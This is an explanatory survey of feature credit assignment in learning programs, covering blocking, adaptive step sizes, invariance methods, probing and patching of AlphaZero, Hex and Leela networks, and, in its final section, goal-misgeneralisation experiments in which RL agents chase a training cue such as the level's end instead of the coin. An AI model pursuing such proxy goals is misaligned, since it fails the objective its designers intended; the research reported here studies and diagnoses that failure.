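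Rescorla and Wagner's full model allows faster learning on trials with food than without it. If α is twice as large on food trials, the second group's average prediction rises to 2/3, and X ends at 4/9. In the first group the predictions become exact, so the difference in speed has no lasting effect and X stays at 1/3. Nicholas Mackintosh (1975) offered another explanation, in which animals pay less attention to X when A and B are better predictors. In a learning program, that would mean giving X a smaller step size.

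### An early lead for the wrong feature

Blocking protects whichever feature was learned first, even a spurious one. Suppose a program has learned a weight of 1 for a spurious feature S. It then trains on positions where S always appears together with M, which does cause the win. The program already predicts these wins correctly, so M keeps a weight of 0, and the program will fail when S appears without M.

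Exceptions can undo this. When S appears alone and the game is lost, the error is −1, and with α at 0.2 the weight of S falls to 0.8. The next positions with both features start with an error of 0.2, which S and M share, so S recovers to 0.9 and M rises to 0.1. If many ordinary positions come between exceptions, each exception and the recovery after it leave S with nine tenths of its previous weight. S falls below 0.1 after 22 exceptions, which takes about 2,200 positions if one in 100 is an exception, and it never falls that low if there are no exceptions.

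Neural networks have a related problem that Pezeshki and colleagues (2021) call gradient starvation. Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, summarise it as dominant features suppressing the learning of others, and they found a similar effect in agents that learned two goals one after the other in a maze.

A network that estimates the chance of a win can be trained so that each correction is proportional to the gap between the result and the estimate. If it estimates 0.5 for a position in a game that is then won, the gap is 0.5. Once one feature has added 5 to the log-odds of winning, the estimate is 0.993 and the gap is 0.007. The weights of all the other features in that position then change about 75 times more slowly. They still change, because the gap never reaches zero, but training may end long before they match the first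 feature's weight.

A feature can dominate the prediction without appearing first. If two features always occur together and one has an input value of 3 while the other has a value of 1, the larger one gets corrections three times as large. Its weight is also multiplied by a larger input, so it contributes nine times as much to the prediction (0.9 against 0.1). Competition between features therefore tends to favour those that are early, large or easy to compute, whether or not they are reliable. Competition removes redundant credit, but moving the credit to the right feature requires varied experience.

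### A learning rate for each feature

A large step size lets the program learn quickly from the features that matter, but it also lets chance errors keep changing the weights of those that don't. The resulting error grows with the number of features. Suppose every input and the unpredictable part of the outcome each have a variance of 1. By a standard approximation, n inputs with step size α then add about αn/(2 − αn) to the squared error. With α at 0.01, one input adds about 0.005. A hundred inputs add about 1, which doubles the error, even if 99 of them are irrelevant.

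Sutton (1992), in *Adapting Bias by Gradient Descent*, gave each input its own step size and had the program learn these as well. The method is called incremental delta-bar-delta, or IDBD. It writes the step size as αᵢ = exp(βᵢ), so that it always stays positive, and makes three updates after each error δ:

βᵢ ← βᵢ + θ δ xᵢ hᵢ

wᵢ ← wᵢ + αᵢ δ xᵢ

hᵢ ← hᵢ(1 − αᵢxᵢ²) + αᵢ δ xᵢ

The factor in brackets is never negative. hᵢ is a fading record of recent changes to the weight, and δxᵢ gives the direction of the newest correction. If the two have the same sign, the weight is still moving in the same direction and its step size grows; otherwise, if the signs are opposite, the step size shrinks. For an irrelevant input, the signs are mostly opposite, because chance moves its weight away from zero and later errors bring it back.

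The first update follows from gradient descent on the squared error. Changing βᵢ changes the prediction by xᵢ times the resulting change in wᵢ, which hᵢ approximates.

Sutton tested IDBD on tasks whose correct weights drift over time. IDBD did better than ordinary least mean squares, which uses the same step size for every input, and it found the optimal step sizes. Drifting tasks are the right test because in a fixed task every step size should eventually fall to zero, whether or not its input matters.

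IDBD still has one setting to choose, θ, and its best value depends on the units of the targets. *Step-size Optimization for Continual Learning* (2024) used target weights that flipped between −1 and 1, then repeated the test with weights ten times smaller and ten times larger. The best θ shifted by five orders of magnitude, while the best single step size for ordinary gradient descent did not shift. A large shift makes sense because δ and hᵢ both grow with the targets, so making the targets a hundred times larger makes δhᵢ ten thousand times larger.

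### Corrections that cancel

Don Beal and Martin Smith developed another way to set the step sizes, which they called temporal coherence. For each weight, the program keeps two running totals of the corrections that temporal-difference learning recommends. Nᵢ is their sum, in which positive and negative corrections cancel. Aᵢ is the sum of their sizes, ignoring sign. The step size is an overall constant times

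αᵢ = |Nᵢ| / Aᵢ

Corrections of +3, +2, −1 and +2 sum to 6, and their absolute values sum to 8, so the ratio is 0.75. Corrections of +3, −2, +1 and −2 sum to 0, so the ratio is 0. If corrections of equal size have random signs, the ratio will typically be about 0.08 after 100 of them and 0.008 after 10,000. Both totals use the recommended corrections before the program multiplies them by the step size, so a weight that has stopped moving still adds to its totals and can start moving again if its corrections begin to agree in sign.

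Smith (1999), in *Temporal Difference Learning in Complex Domains*, first tested temporal coherence on a random walk along seven positions, where the task is to learn the chance of finishing at the right-hand end. With a fixed step size of 0.1, the estimates came close to the true chances within about 50 walks but kept jumping around. With a step size of 0.01, they were much steadier but took about 500 walks to come close. With temporal coherence, they came close in about 50 walks and were as steady as those from the 0.01 step size within about 250.

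Smith then had a chess program learn the values of the pieces from 2,000 games against itself, starting with every piece worth 1. In a typical run, learning was essentially complete after 500 games with temporal coherence, while a good deal remained with a fixed step size. The final values from the two methods did not differ significantly, so temporal coherence mainly made learning faster and more stable. In a match of 2,000 games, the values learned with temporal coherence scored 58 per cent against the textbook values of 1, 3, 3, 5 and 9.

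These tests contained no irrelevant inputs, since every position on the walk and every chess piece had a real value to learn. Smith therefore showed that the method suppresses noise, but not that it can pick out the features that matter. In a case Smith mentions, Don Dailey, a programmer at MIT, used Smith's earlier learning methods to train more than 200 positional weights in the chess program Cilkchess along with the piece values. The piece values developed much as they had without the extra features, and the learned weights scored about 61 per cent against carefully hand-tuned ones.

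Corrections can also cancel either because a feature is irrelevant or because its weight has reached the value that predicts best. In the earlier centre-control example, the corrections to the centre's weight cancel when it reaches 0.14, so temporal coherence would hold it there. The weight is then hard to change because the totals include all past corrections. After 10,000 corrections of equal size that cancel exactly, another 1,000 of that size, all in the same direction, raise the ratio only to 1,000/11,000, or about 0.09.

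### Thousands of irrelevant inputs

Javed, Sharifnassab and Sutton (2024), in *SwiftTD*, extended IDBD to temporal-difference learning. They report that one earlier attempt contained a derivation error, and that another used the wrong target and could fail to raise the step sizes of the right features. SwiftTD also limits how far one update can move a prediction. The sum of αᵢxᵢ² over all features is the fraction of the error that the update removes. With 100 active features, each with a value of 1 and a step size of 0.05, the sum is 5, so the prediction would overshoot its target by four times the original error. SwiftTD scales the steps down to keep the sum within a set limit, such as 0.5, and also lowers the step sizes that caused the excess.

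Javed and colleagues tested SwiftTD on predicting rewards in Atari games while a trained agent played. SwiftTD computed each prediction as a weighted sum of 112,916 inputs, nearly all of which recorded whether a certain pixel had a certain brightness. After two hours of play, its error was no higher than that of a standard method with a single step size in every game, and in some games it was ten times lower. Javed and colleagues tuned both methods separately for each game.

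They also mapped which pixels had received the most credit, measured by summing each pixel's step sizes over all the times it was active. In Pong, these pixels followed the paths of the ball. In Space Invaders, they covered the enemies, the bullets and the flying saucer at the top of the screen. The maps show that SwiftTD concentrated on sensible parts of the picture. But the same agent played throughout, so the test could not show whether these pixels would still predict reward under a different player.

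In *Swift-Sarsa*, Javed and Sutton (2025) adapted the method to an agent that chooses its own actions and tested it on a problem with mostly irrelevant inputs. The agent received either 30,000 or 60,000 inputs, each on or off, and only two of them mattered. Every 50 to 70 steps, one of those two came on. If the agent then chose the matching action out of four, it received a reward four to six steps later. The other inputs came on at random, each about 5 per cent of the time at first, with the rate drifting between 1 and 10 per cent. On a typical step, about 1,500 or 3,000 irrelevant inputs were on and both relevant ones were off.

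Over 300,000 steps, the agent came close to the highest possible average reward for a wide range of settings, though it did worse with 60,000 inputs than with 30,000. The two relevant inputs came on only about 5,000 times in all, so the result is strong evidence that learned step sizes can find a few useful features among many useless ones.

The irrelevant inputs in this test, however, had no connection with reward, so they could get credit only by chance. A spurious feature, in the sense used here, does correlate with success in training, and its corrections agree just as a useful feature's do. IDBD and its successors would therefore raise its step size. They protect a program against coincidences in a limited sample, but not against correlations that are dependable yet misleading.

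### One position from each game

A program can also learn features that only identify particular games. Silver, Huang and colleagues describe this problem in *Mastering the Game of Go with Deep Neural Networks and Tree Search*. They first trained AlphaGo's value network to predict the results of human games from an internet Go server, using the positions from complete games. Successive positions in a game differ by just one stone but share the same result. If the network can recognise a game from an unusual arrangement in one corner, it can predict the winner from memory without evaluating the position.

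The mean squared error was 0.19 on the training games and 0.37 on the test games. Silver and colleagues concluded that the network had memorised the results. They then had AlphaGo's policy network play against itself and collected 30 million new positions, each from a separate game.

| Training data | Error on training positions | Error on new positions | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complete human games | 0.19 | 0.37 | 0.18 |
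| One position from each self-play game | 0.226 | 0.234 | 0.008 |

Silver and colleagues had trained a policy network on about 30 million positions from human games on the same server. At about 150 moves per game, those positions would contain only some 200,000 separate results, compared with 30 million in the new data. In the new data, a corner arrangement appears in games with different results unless it really affects who wins. The network could no longer memorise the results, so its error on the training positions rose, as expected.

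Silver and colleagues changed the players as well as the sampling, so the error may have fallen from 0.37 to 0.234 partly because self-play games are easier to predict. The gap between the two errors within each row is better evidence. It nearly disappeared, which shows that the network had stopped relying on which game a position came from.

Sampling this way doesn't remove correlations that run through all the games. If the policy network always mishandles a certain kind of position, that mistake will recur across the 30 million games. Silver and colleagues did guard against a similar problem when training the policy network itself. They had it play against randomly chosen earlier versions, which kept it from adapting too closely to its current version.

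### Features that predict in every environment

Comparing different kinds of data can expose a spurious feature that more data of the same kind cannot. Suppose the centre-control program plays against three groups of opponents. In every group, a piece lead adds 0.4 to the chance of winning, and controlling the centre adds nothing. The groups differ only in how often players who control the centre also have a piece lead.

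| Group | Piece lead with the centre | Piece lead without the centre | Apparent weight of the centre | Weight of the piece lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 75% | 25% | 0.2 | 0.4 |
| Second | 50% | 50% | 0 | 0.4 |
| Third | 25% | 75% | −0.2 | 0.4 |

A program that measures only the centre and trains on an equal mixture of the first two groups gives the centre a weight of 0.1, so mixing the data halves the error but doesn't remove it. A program that compares the groups can detect that the centre's weight changes between them while the weight of the piece lead does not, and can then drop the centre.

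Lyle turned this idea into a method for reinforcement learning. The method assumes that the environments share the same causes of reward and differ through interventions on other variables, which set those variables or change how they vary from outside. It first finds the variables that predict the reward in the same way in every environment. It then looks for the variables that predict those, and continues backwards until it finds no more. The backward steps are needed because a value function has to predict later rewards too. When balancing a pole on a moving cart, the cart's position and the pole's angle are enough to predict the present reward, but predicting later rewards also requires their speeds.

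Lyle tested the method on a small problem with three variables. The first two changed at random and determined the reward, while the third was a noisy copy of the second's previous value. The three training environments had different amounts of noise. The method kept the first two variables and discarded the third. Lyle then fitted one linear predictor to those two variables and another to all three, and set the third variable to values that had not occurred in training. The two-variable predictor made no errors, but the three-variable predictor's errors grew with the value of the third variable, since even a weight of 0.01 on a variable produces an error of 10 when that variable reaches 1,000.

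A harder test used a neural network. The agent had to swing up a pole on a cart, and it received both the true state with a little random noise added and a noise-free copy multiplied by 1 in one training environment and by 2 in the other. The copy was more accurate in training, so relying on it made sense there, but in the test environment the multiplier was 3. To make the network discard what differed between environments, Lyle trained a second network to predict the environment from the agent's internal features, and trained those features to make the prediction fail. The resulting agent lost much less performance in the test environment than one that had simply trained on both training environments together, which failed even when the true state had no noise.

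Lyle obtained these results with two or three training environments, whereas in other researchers' experiments, agents trained in standard ways had needed many thousands to cope with new environments. The method needs so few because it makes the assumption about shared causes, and it depends on that assumption being true. Comparing training environments cannot expose a spurious variable that has the same value in all of them. Lyle proves this by showing that a set of features that includes such a variable passes every test in training, then fails when the variable starts to change. If the centre-control program's opponents had all come from the first group, there would have been no basis for dropping the centre.

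The basic method is also hard to use with many variables, because it examines combinations of them and the number of combinations doubles with each added variable. Samuel's 38 terms would have about 275 billion combinations. The neural version avoids this search but is no longer guaranteed to find the right features. In an experiment on copying an expert's movements from new camera angles, its errors still increased during training, though more slowly than those of the other methods.

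Requiring a feature to have the same relationship to the outcome in every setting may also exclude useful features. A lead of one piece might add 0.4 to the chance of winning in games between strong players, but only 0.2 in games between beginners, who often lose the lead again. Its weight differs between the two, but a program should pursue it in both. To be useful for choosing moves, a feature may only need to help in every setting, even if the amount varies.

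### Acting on the feature

An agent can do something that a learner working from recorded games cannot. It can obtain a feature without whatever usually comes with it. In the original training games, the centre appeared to be worth 0.2 only because players who held it were usually ahead in pieces. Now suppose the program takes the centre in half its games, chosen without regard to whether it is ahead. If it has a piece lead half the time, it wins with probability

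0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.6

when it takes the centre, and with the same probability when it does not. The apparent value of the centre falls from 0.2 to 0. Only the cost in time remains, so the program has no more reason to go there.

This works for the same reason as a randomised medical trial, which Lyle uses as an example of an intervention. Patients who choose a drug for themselves may differ from those who don't, but assigning the drug by coin toss makes the two groups alike on average. A program that pursues a spurious feature runs a rough version of this trial. It cuts the link between the feature and its usual causes, and the losses that follow are evidence against the feature. For example, a program that had learned from masters' games to give away its queen would soon lose enough games of its own to learn not to.

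The correction takes longer if the program keeps training on its old games. With 1,000 old games and 1,000 new ones, the centre's weight is 0.1. Reducing it to 0.01 would take 19,000 new games.

Learning can also stop before it has fully corrected a weight. Suppose the program measures only the centre and has learned a constant of 0.5 and a centre weight of 0.2. It now takes the centre in every game. It predicts a 70 per cent chance of winning but wins only 60 per cent of its games, ignoring the time penalty. Because the constant and the centre are both present in every position, the error of −0.1 lowers their weights equally, by 0.05 each. The program now predicts 0.45 + 0.15 = 0.6, which is correct, so learning stops.

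The centre still has a weight of 0.15. The program estimates that it would win only 45 per cent of its games without the centre, but the true figure is 60 per cent. Because of this low estimate, the program always takes the centre, so its games contain no positions without the centre to compare with. More games of the same kind would therefore not correct the estimate.

A little random play is enough to test whether taking the centre helps. If the program chooses at random in 5 per cent of 10,000 games, and half of those choices leave the centre alone, it gets 250 games without the centre. The win rate in 250 games has a standard error of about 3 percentage points, so a gap of 15 points would be clear. The random choices must not depend on who is ahead. A policy that copies strong players may take the centre only when they would, and its games would then show the same misleading correlation.

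Learning from its own play also corrects a program's overvalued features more readily than its undervalued ones, because the program chooses moves that lead to the features it overvalues and so keeps getting evidence about them. It gets less evidence about the features it undervalues because it avoids them. If it wrongly evaluates a certain sacrifice as losing, it will not play the sacrifice and will not learn that it wins, unless an opponent's move or a random move leads to the position.

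A program keeps overvaluing a feature if no opponent exploits the mistake, as with the overextended centre in self-play. A program whose weights are fixed after training can't learn from its losses, so it can lose to the same attack game after game.

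## What trained game networks represent

Finding a misleading feature before an opponent exploits it requires working out what the value function responds to, but a neural network has no list of terms to read. AlphaZero's chess network represents each position as 16,384 numbers, called activations, at each of its 20 layers. Researchers search these activations for familiar features, then test whether the network uses the ones they find.

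### Reading a concept from the activations

A probe is a small model that learns to predict a concept from a network's activations while the network itself stays fixed. The concept can be anything a person can calculate from the board, such as mobility. A linear probe predicts it with a weighted sum:

ĉ = w₁z₁ + w₂z₂ + … + wₙzₙ + b

Each z is an activation at one layer, and the weights and the constant b belong to the probe. For a numerical concept, the usual measure of success is

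r² = 1 − (sum of squared errors) / (sum of squared differences between the concept and its average)

A perfect probe gets 1, and a probe that always guesses the average gets 0.

McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2021), in *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero*, trained probes at every layer of the network and at many points during a million training steps. They used positions from 100,000 human games and tested each probe on positions left out of its training. A probe with 16,384 inputs could learn a complicated rule of its own, so they penalised large weights, which pushed most weights to zero. The board already contains the information needed for every concept, so they also trained probes directly on the network's input to see whether later layers made a concept easier to read.

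Many chess concepts could be predicted more accurately from AlphaZero's activations as training progressed, and the improvement often began around step 32,000. Predictions of the overall evaluation from Stockfish 8, an older version with hand-written features, reached an r² above 0.75 by the tenth layer after 64,000 steps. AlphaZero had learned only from self-play, without Stockfish's features or any human games.

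In 12 of the probe's worst errors, it rated White's position higher than Stockfish did, and in all 12 White could capture Black's queen. Stockfish can leave such captures out of its evaluation because its search continues through exchanges. AlphaZero's search may stop halfway through an exchange, so its network has to account for the capture. Another probe could detect whether the opponent was threatening checkmate. McGrath and colleagues concluded that the network looks at least one move ahead.

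### What AlphaZero's values go with

To relate concepts to the value function, McGrath and colleagues also ran a regression in the other direction. They predicted AlphaZero's value v from a handful of concepts:

v̂ = tanh(w₁c₁ + w₂c₂ + … + b)

The tanh function maps the sum to the range from −1 to 1, which is the range of AlphaZero's values. When the concepts were just the differences in the number of each type of piece, after about 128,000 steps the fitted weights approached the textbook values, from 9 for a queen down to 1 for a pawn, which AlphaZero had never been given.

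A second regression used broader concepts from Stockfish. Material gained weight first, at about 16,000 steps. King safety, threats and mobility followed from about 32,000, while space gained weight late and its weight stayed small. Vladimir Kramnik, a former world champion, reached similar conclusions from samples of 100 games between successive versions, before he knew these results. He thought the version from step 16,000 evaluated material crudely and the one from step 32,000 evaluated it soundly. He thought the next version, from step 64,000, handled king safety better.

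The fitted weights describe which concepts AlphaZero's values correlate with, and they have the same weakness as weights learned from game results. If a network's value depended only on the piece lead, a researcher who regressed it on control of the centre alone would still find a positive weight for the centre, as the learner did in the earlier centre example. Adding the piece lead to the regression would correct this, but the researcher would have to think of it first.

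In well-trained AlphaZero networks, the probe's accuracy at predicting Stockfish's material score rose over the first layers and then fell sharply in the later ones. Stockfish's score includes adjustments for the position as well as a count of pieces. The plain difference in piece counts became easier to predict in later layers, so AlphaZero seems to represent which side is ahead but value the material differently from Stockfish. McGrath and colleagues also suggest that the network uses some quantities computed in early layers for further calculations and then discards them, or stores them in a form that a linear probe cannot read.

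### The same questions in Hex

In Hex, two players take turns filling cells, and each tries to connect two opposite sides of the board. Lovering, Forde and colleagues studied an AlphaZero-style program on a 9-by-9 board in *Evaluation Beyond Task Performance* (2022). The concepts they looked for included the bridge, a pair of pieces with two empty cells between them. If the opponent fills one cell, the player fills the other, so the opponent cannot separate the pieces.

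Lovering and colleagues made thousands of boards with and without each concept and trained linear probes to tell them apart. As a control, they rearranged the cells at random, using the same rearrangement for every board. The shuffled boards contained the same information but no longer made sense as Hex positions. The difference in accuracy between normal and shuffled boards showed how much of the probe's accuracy came from the network's knowledge of Hex.

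They also tested whether the program could use each concept. For the bridge, they built boards on which the program would win if it completed the connection and lose if it did not. By the end of training, it passed these tests for the bridge and the other connecting patterns. Its results on the tests generally began to improve before the probes' accuracy did. The search apparently found the right moves first, and the network then learned the concepts as it learned to predict the moves the search chose.

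The program did worse with dead cells, which cannot affect the result whoever fills them. Probes detected them less well, and at the end of training the program still filled a dead cell in 25 per cent of the tests. Like AlphaGo's slack moves, such a move doesn't affect the outcome if the result is already settled. Training only on results does little to make a program represent a concept that matters to people but rarely changes who wins.

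Patterns that could win immediately were easiest for probes to detect in the last layers, while patterns that would help only later were easiest to detect in the middle layers. Lovering and colleagues did not test whether the program misplayed particular boards because it failed to represent a bridge on them, so the probe results and the playing tests are known to agree only in aggregate.

### Why a successful probe does not prove use

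A probe can succeed on a concept that the network does not use. Suppose that, in the centre example, a layer encodes only the piece lead. A probe that predicts "centre" whenever there is a lead will still be right 75 per cent of the time, because the two usually occur together. Even if the layer also encodes the centre, later layers may not use it.

Pálsson and Björnsson (2024), in *Empirical Evaluation of Concept Probing for Game-Playing Agents*, measured how much individual concepts matter to Stockfish 15.1, whose evaluation function is a small neural network. They retrained the network several times, each time leaving out every training position that contained a particular concept. If a concept is important, a network trained without it should play worse, so they had each restricted version play 9,000 games against the normal one.

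| Positions left out of training | Score against the normal version | Loss in rating points |
|---|---|---|
| Only one side has a queen | 45.5% | 31.6 |
| Only one side has two bishops | 46.9% | 21.7 |
| Only one side has two rooks | 48.3% | 11.7 |
| Only one side has two knights | 48.6% | 10.0 |
| Each side has one bishop, on opposite colours | 49.0% | 6.7 |
| Five pawns on dark squares | 49.7% | 1.8 |

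Leaving out the last concept, a control that Pálsson and Björnsson expected to be irrelevant, caused a loss within the margin of error. Probes detected the bishop pair and the knight pair almost equally well in the normal network, yet leaving out the bishop pair lost about twice as many points as leaving out the knight pair. Across the six concepts, probe accuracy had a correlation of about 0.7 with importance. The drop in probe accuracy after retraining had a higher correlation, between 0.83 and 0.92. Six concepts are too few to estimate these correlations precisely, but the two pairs are enough to show that probe accuracy is a poor guide to importance.

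Retraining also changed how the networks valued pieces. The network trained without bishop-pair advantages undervalued the second bishop, and the one trained without knight-pair advantages overvalued the second knight. Each had to extrapolate from what it had learned about single pieces. Leaving out positions can also remove other useful information, so the rating losses only approximately measure how much each concept contributes to playing strength.

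Probes can also miss information that a network holds. Pálsson and Björnsson trained a network to compress a chess position into 32 numbers and then rebuild it, which it did almost perfectly. As training went on, a linear probe got worse at reading from the 32 numbers whether White had a queen. The information must still have been there, since the network used those numbers to put the queen back on the board, and a probe with hidden layers could still read it. A fall in a linear probe's accuracy, such as the one for material in AlphaZero, may therefore mean only that the network has changed how it stores the information.

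### Centre control on a shuffled board

In Chess960, the pieces on each player's back row start in a random order, so opening knowledge is of little use, but controlling the centre still helps. In *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess*, Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues (2025) used this variant to test the searchless 270-million-parameter network of Ruoss and colleagues. They trained probes for six concepts on standard chess positions, then tested them on 240 Chess960 positions that strong players had labelled.

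Probe accuracy fell for every concept. With the most accurate type of probe, it fell from 84 to 72 per cent on knight outposts and from 77 to 73 per cent on control of the centre. The abstract gives the overall drop as 10 to 20 per cent, but the detailed results show drops of about 1.5 to 12 percentage points. Control of the centre had the smallest drop with each of the three types of probe.

Lomasov and colleagues conclude that the network relies on memorised patterns. The network plays much worse in Chess960, which fits that conclusion. But the probes, like the network, were trained on standard positions, so some of the drop may come from the probes. Each concept was also tested on only 40 Chess960 positions, so chance could account for several points. The experiment shows that a probe's result may not carry over to unfamiliar positions, but it does not measure how much of the network's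 knowledge is memorised.

Accuracy also fell with depth, from as high as 85 per cent in the early layers to between 50 and 65 per cent by layer 15. Lomasov and colleagues describe the later layers as alien to human thinking. The compression experiment suggests a milder explanation, that the information is still there in a less convenient form. Their neural probe did not recover it, but that probe was the least accurate at almost everything, perhaps because it was trained on too few positions.

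### Tracing a value to objects on the screen

Attribution connects features to a value more directly than probing does. It estimates how much each activation raised or lowered the network's output for a particular input. In *Understanding RL Vision*, Hilton and colleagues (2020) applied it to an agent that plays CoinRun, a video game in which a character runs and jumps past obstacles to reach a coin. They grouped activations that tended to occur together into a small number of features. These features detected objects in the game, and Hilton and colleagues built an interface that shows how each object affects the value function and the policy.

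With this interface they could go through the agent's failures step by step. One happened because an obstacle was temporarily hidden from view. They also found false detections, where the network responded to a feature that was not there. A false detection changes the value just as a real one does, so if a value function adds 0.2 when it detects a coin, background that triggers the coin detector also adds 0.2, and the agent has a reason to head for it.

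Attribution describes only the scenes that researchers examine. If the coin is always at the right-hand end of the level, researchers can't tell from a high value for the coin whether the agent is pursuing the coin or the end of the level. Agents trained on such levels often miss the coin when it is moved.

### Does Leela look ahead?

A network that works out the consequences of a move depends less on surface features such as piece count. In one chess puzzle, White moves a knight to g6, where a pawn has to capture it, and White's rook then gives checkmate on h4. A value function that counted pieces would give White a lower score for losing the knight, but a network that represented the rook move in advance could still play the sacrifice.

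*Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (Jenner, Kapur and colleagues, 2024) looked for such representations in Leela Chess Zero's network, run without search. The network keeps separate activations for each of the 64 squares. Jenner and colleagues chose about 22,500 puzzles that Leela solved and a weaker network did not, so that simple rules of thumb were unlikely to be enough to solve them.

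A probe could read Leela's own next move after the opponent's reply, such as the rook move to h4, with 92 per cent accuracy. In *38.3*, an episode of the podcast AXRP (Filan, 2024), Jenner said that the probe alone would have been suggestive but hard to interpret, which is why the researchers also intervened on the network.

Jenner and colleagues' main intervention was activation patching. They made a small change to the board that spoiled the winning move, ran the network on both boards, and copied one square's activations from the changed board into the run on the original. If this lowered the probability the network gave the correct move, that square had held information the network used to choose it. At layer 10, patching the square of the later move, such as h4, typically had an effect equivalent to lowering the correct move's probability from 50 to 13 per cent. Excluding the first move's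 destination and the square where the boards differed, the largest effect from any other square was less than a third as big.

They also found a component in a later layer that often carries information from the later move's square to the first move's square. It has 4,096 connections, one for each ordered pair of squares. Cutting only the connection from the later move's square to the first move's square had a much larger effect than cutting the other 4,095 together. In more than 10 per cent of the puzzles, the damage was at least equivalent to a fall from 50 to 18 per cent. The effects varied widely, though, and Jenner told Filan that some puzzles showed none.

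Jenner and colleagues report that the results also hold for Leela's value network, which shares most of its layers with the policy. Jenner told Filan about an informal test on a few positions with two ways to force mate. Interfering with one way left the network's evaluation high, but interfering with both lowered it.

### The case against learned search

One critic argued that all this evidence also fits a network that has memorised patterns spanning several moves. A pattern for the knight sacrifice would have to include h4, because the rook must be able to go there. Damaging the activations on h4 would then disrupt the pattern, even if the network had not calculated any moves ahead.

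The critic tested Leela on 1,895 composed chess problems, each with a single winning move. Leela's first choice was correct in slightly more than half. Its value network gave White a winning chance of about 40 per cent in the problems Leela solved and about 30 per cent in the others. If Leela had found the winning moves by seeing the forced win, the estimates for the solved problems should have been close to 100 per cent. The estimates did not depend on the number of moves to mate, but they fell towards zero when White was far behind in pieces, even when Leela had picked the winning move. The value network was therefore relying heavily on the piece count in these problems.

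One of the researchers behind the original study replied that the problems were probably too hard. Leela may often have picked the right move because it looked natural, without representing why the move won. The original study had tried to exclude such cases by discarding puzzles that the weaker network could solve. The researcher thought it plausible that look-ahead accounts for only a small part of Leela's strength, and the critic accepted that Leela might sometimes combine look-ahead with pattern recognition.

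Cruz (2025), in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, extended the experiments to longer lines and found faint traces of moves as far ahead as the seventh, counting both sides' moves. The component that Jenner and colleagues had found seemed to respond to the same arrangement of moves whether it came at the start of a line or later. Such reuse would be less likely if the network stored separate memorised patterns.

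Cruz also examined 609 puzzles with two first moves that Leela rated about equally. Interfering with the follow-up to one move often made Leela more likely to choose the other, as expected if the network compares lines of play. But the results depended strongly on the type of position, and Cruz could not tell whether the network was planning or matching sophisticated patterns.

### Correct moves that the last layers override

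Even if Leela looks ahead, its other preferences can still determine the move. In *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025) worked out which move Leela would choose if its calculation stopped after each layer. They found 8,648 difficult puzzles in which an earlier layer ranked the correct move first but the final output did not. By the same criteria, Leela solved 23,601. They repeated the tests of Jenner and colleagues on the puzzles Leela got wrong and still found signs of look-ahead, though somewhat weaker ones.

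In 87 per cent of these failures, the correct line involved a sacrifice, and in 68 per cent Leela chose a quiet move instead. To see what each layer favoured, Sandmann and colleagues measured how much its preferred moves would change a concept c, such as king safety:

Δc = Σ π(m) [c(s′) − c(s)]

Here π(m) is the probability that the layer gives to move m, and s and s′ are the positions before and after it. If a layer gives 70 per cent to a move that adds 10 points of king safety and 30 per cent to one that removes 20, Δc is 7 − 6 = 1. The formula measures how strongly a policy favours moves that increase a feature, whatever the reason. Early and middle layers favoured attack, while the last layers shifted towards protecting Leela's own king and reducing the opponent's threats.

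Sandmann and colleagues then altered the activations at layer 13 to make the policy less sensitive to the opponent's threats. Leela now solved 71.7 per cent of the puzzles it had got wrong in this way. On a separate set of 10,000 puzzles, it solved 519 more and failed 129 that it had solved before. Changes in random directions helped much less, so the preference for safety affects the choice of move.

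The experiment is weaker evidence that the change simply uncovers a solution the network has already calculated, because the altered network also solved about a third of the puzzles that no layer had solved before. The answer to these puzzles is so often a sacrifice that making any player more aggressive should help.

In 97 per cent of these mistakes, Leela's value network gave a better winning chance to the position after the correct move than to the position after the policy's move. A program that compared those two positions by value would therefore usually have chosen the sacrifice. The preference for safety was in the policy, which had learned it from games where safe moves are usually good.

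Sandmann and colleagues checked what the policy would have learned from these puzzles. Leela's policy learns to imitate its search's choices, and on these positions an average of 93 per cent of the search went to the correct move. The puzzles had probably never come up in training, so training had not corrected the preference there. Leela still finds the sacrifices with enough search during play, but the last layer makes it search longer. On the puzzles the policy already solves, the same layer makes the search more efficient.

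## Experiments with misleading cues in training

Nobody deliberately trained Leela to prefer safe moves, so researchers could only infer how the preference arose. In other experiments, researchers deliberately add a misleading cue that occurs together with the reward throughout training. They then separate the two to see which one the agent pursues.

### The coin at the end of the level

*Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) gave the first experimental demonstrations of goal misgeneralisation in such systems. The best-known experiment used CoinRun, where the agent starts at the left of a level and gets a reward of 10 for reaching the coin and no other reward. In training, the coin was always at the right-hand end, next to a wall, and reaching it ended the level. Running to the right and going for the coin therefore earned the same reward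 in all 100,000 training levels.

Langosco and colleagues then placed the coin at random. The agent still avoided enemies and obstacles, but it generally ran past the coin to the end of the level.

An agent that ignores the coin will often run into it by accident, which makes the failure rate hard to interpret. *CoinRun* (2023), a replication with the same amount of training, reports that the agent got the moved coin in 59.13 per cent of levels. A program that chose at random between three rightward moves got it in 55.50 per cent. The agent failed in about 41 per cent of levels, but the small gap between the two programs is better evidence of its goal. The agent's skill at avoiding monsters and lava could account for that gap.

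The original 100,000 training levels varied widely in layout and obstacles, but the coin was always at the end. When Langosco and colleagues placed it at random in just 2 per cent of the levels, the agent went for the coin far more often, and raising that percentage helped further. Shah, Varma and colleagues found in *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) that spreading the coins over the rightmost fifth of each level was enough for the agent to find coins anywhere.

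Other tasks need more variety than this. Langosco and colleagues also trained an agent to find cheese that was always in the upper right corner of a maze. When they moved the cheese, the agent still went to that corner. They then trained agents with the cheese placed at random within regions of different sizes around the corner. The agents still used location as a cue unless the region was quite large.

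In another maze, the reward during training was a yellow diagonal line. In the test, the agent could choose between a yellow gem and a red diagonal line, and it went for the gem in 89 per cent of 102 trials. Neither choice was clearly wrong, because nothing in training had indicated whether the colour or the shape mattered.

In a fourth task, the cue itself helped the agent earn rewards. The agent collected keys and used them to open chests, and only opening a chest earned a reward. Training mazes had twice as many chests as keys, so every key was worth collecting. In test mazes with twice as many keys as chests, the agent went out of its way to collect all the keys before opening the last chest. Sometimes it tried to reach the pictures of keys in its inventory, at the top of the screen.

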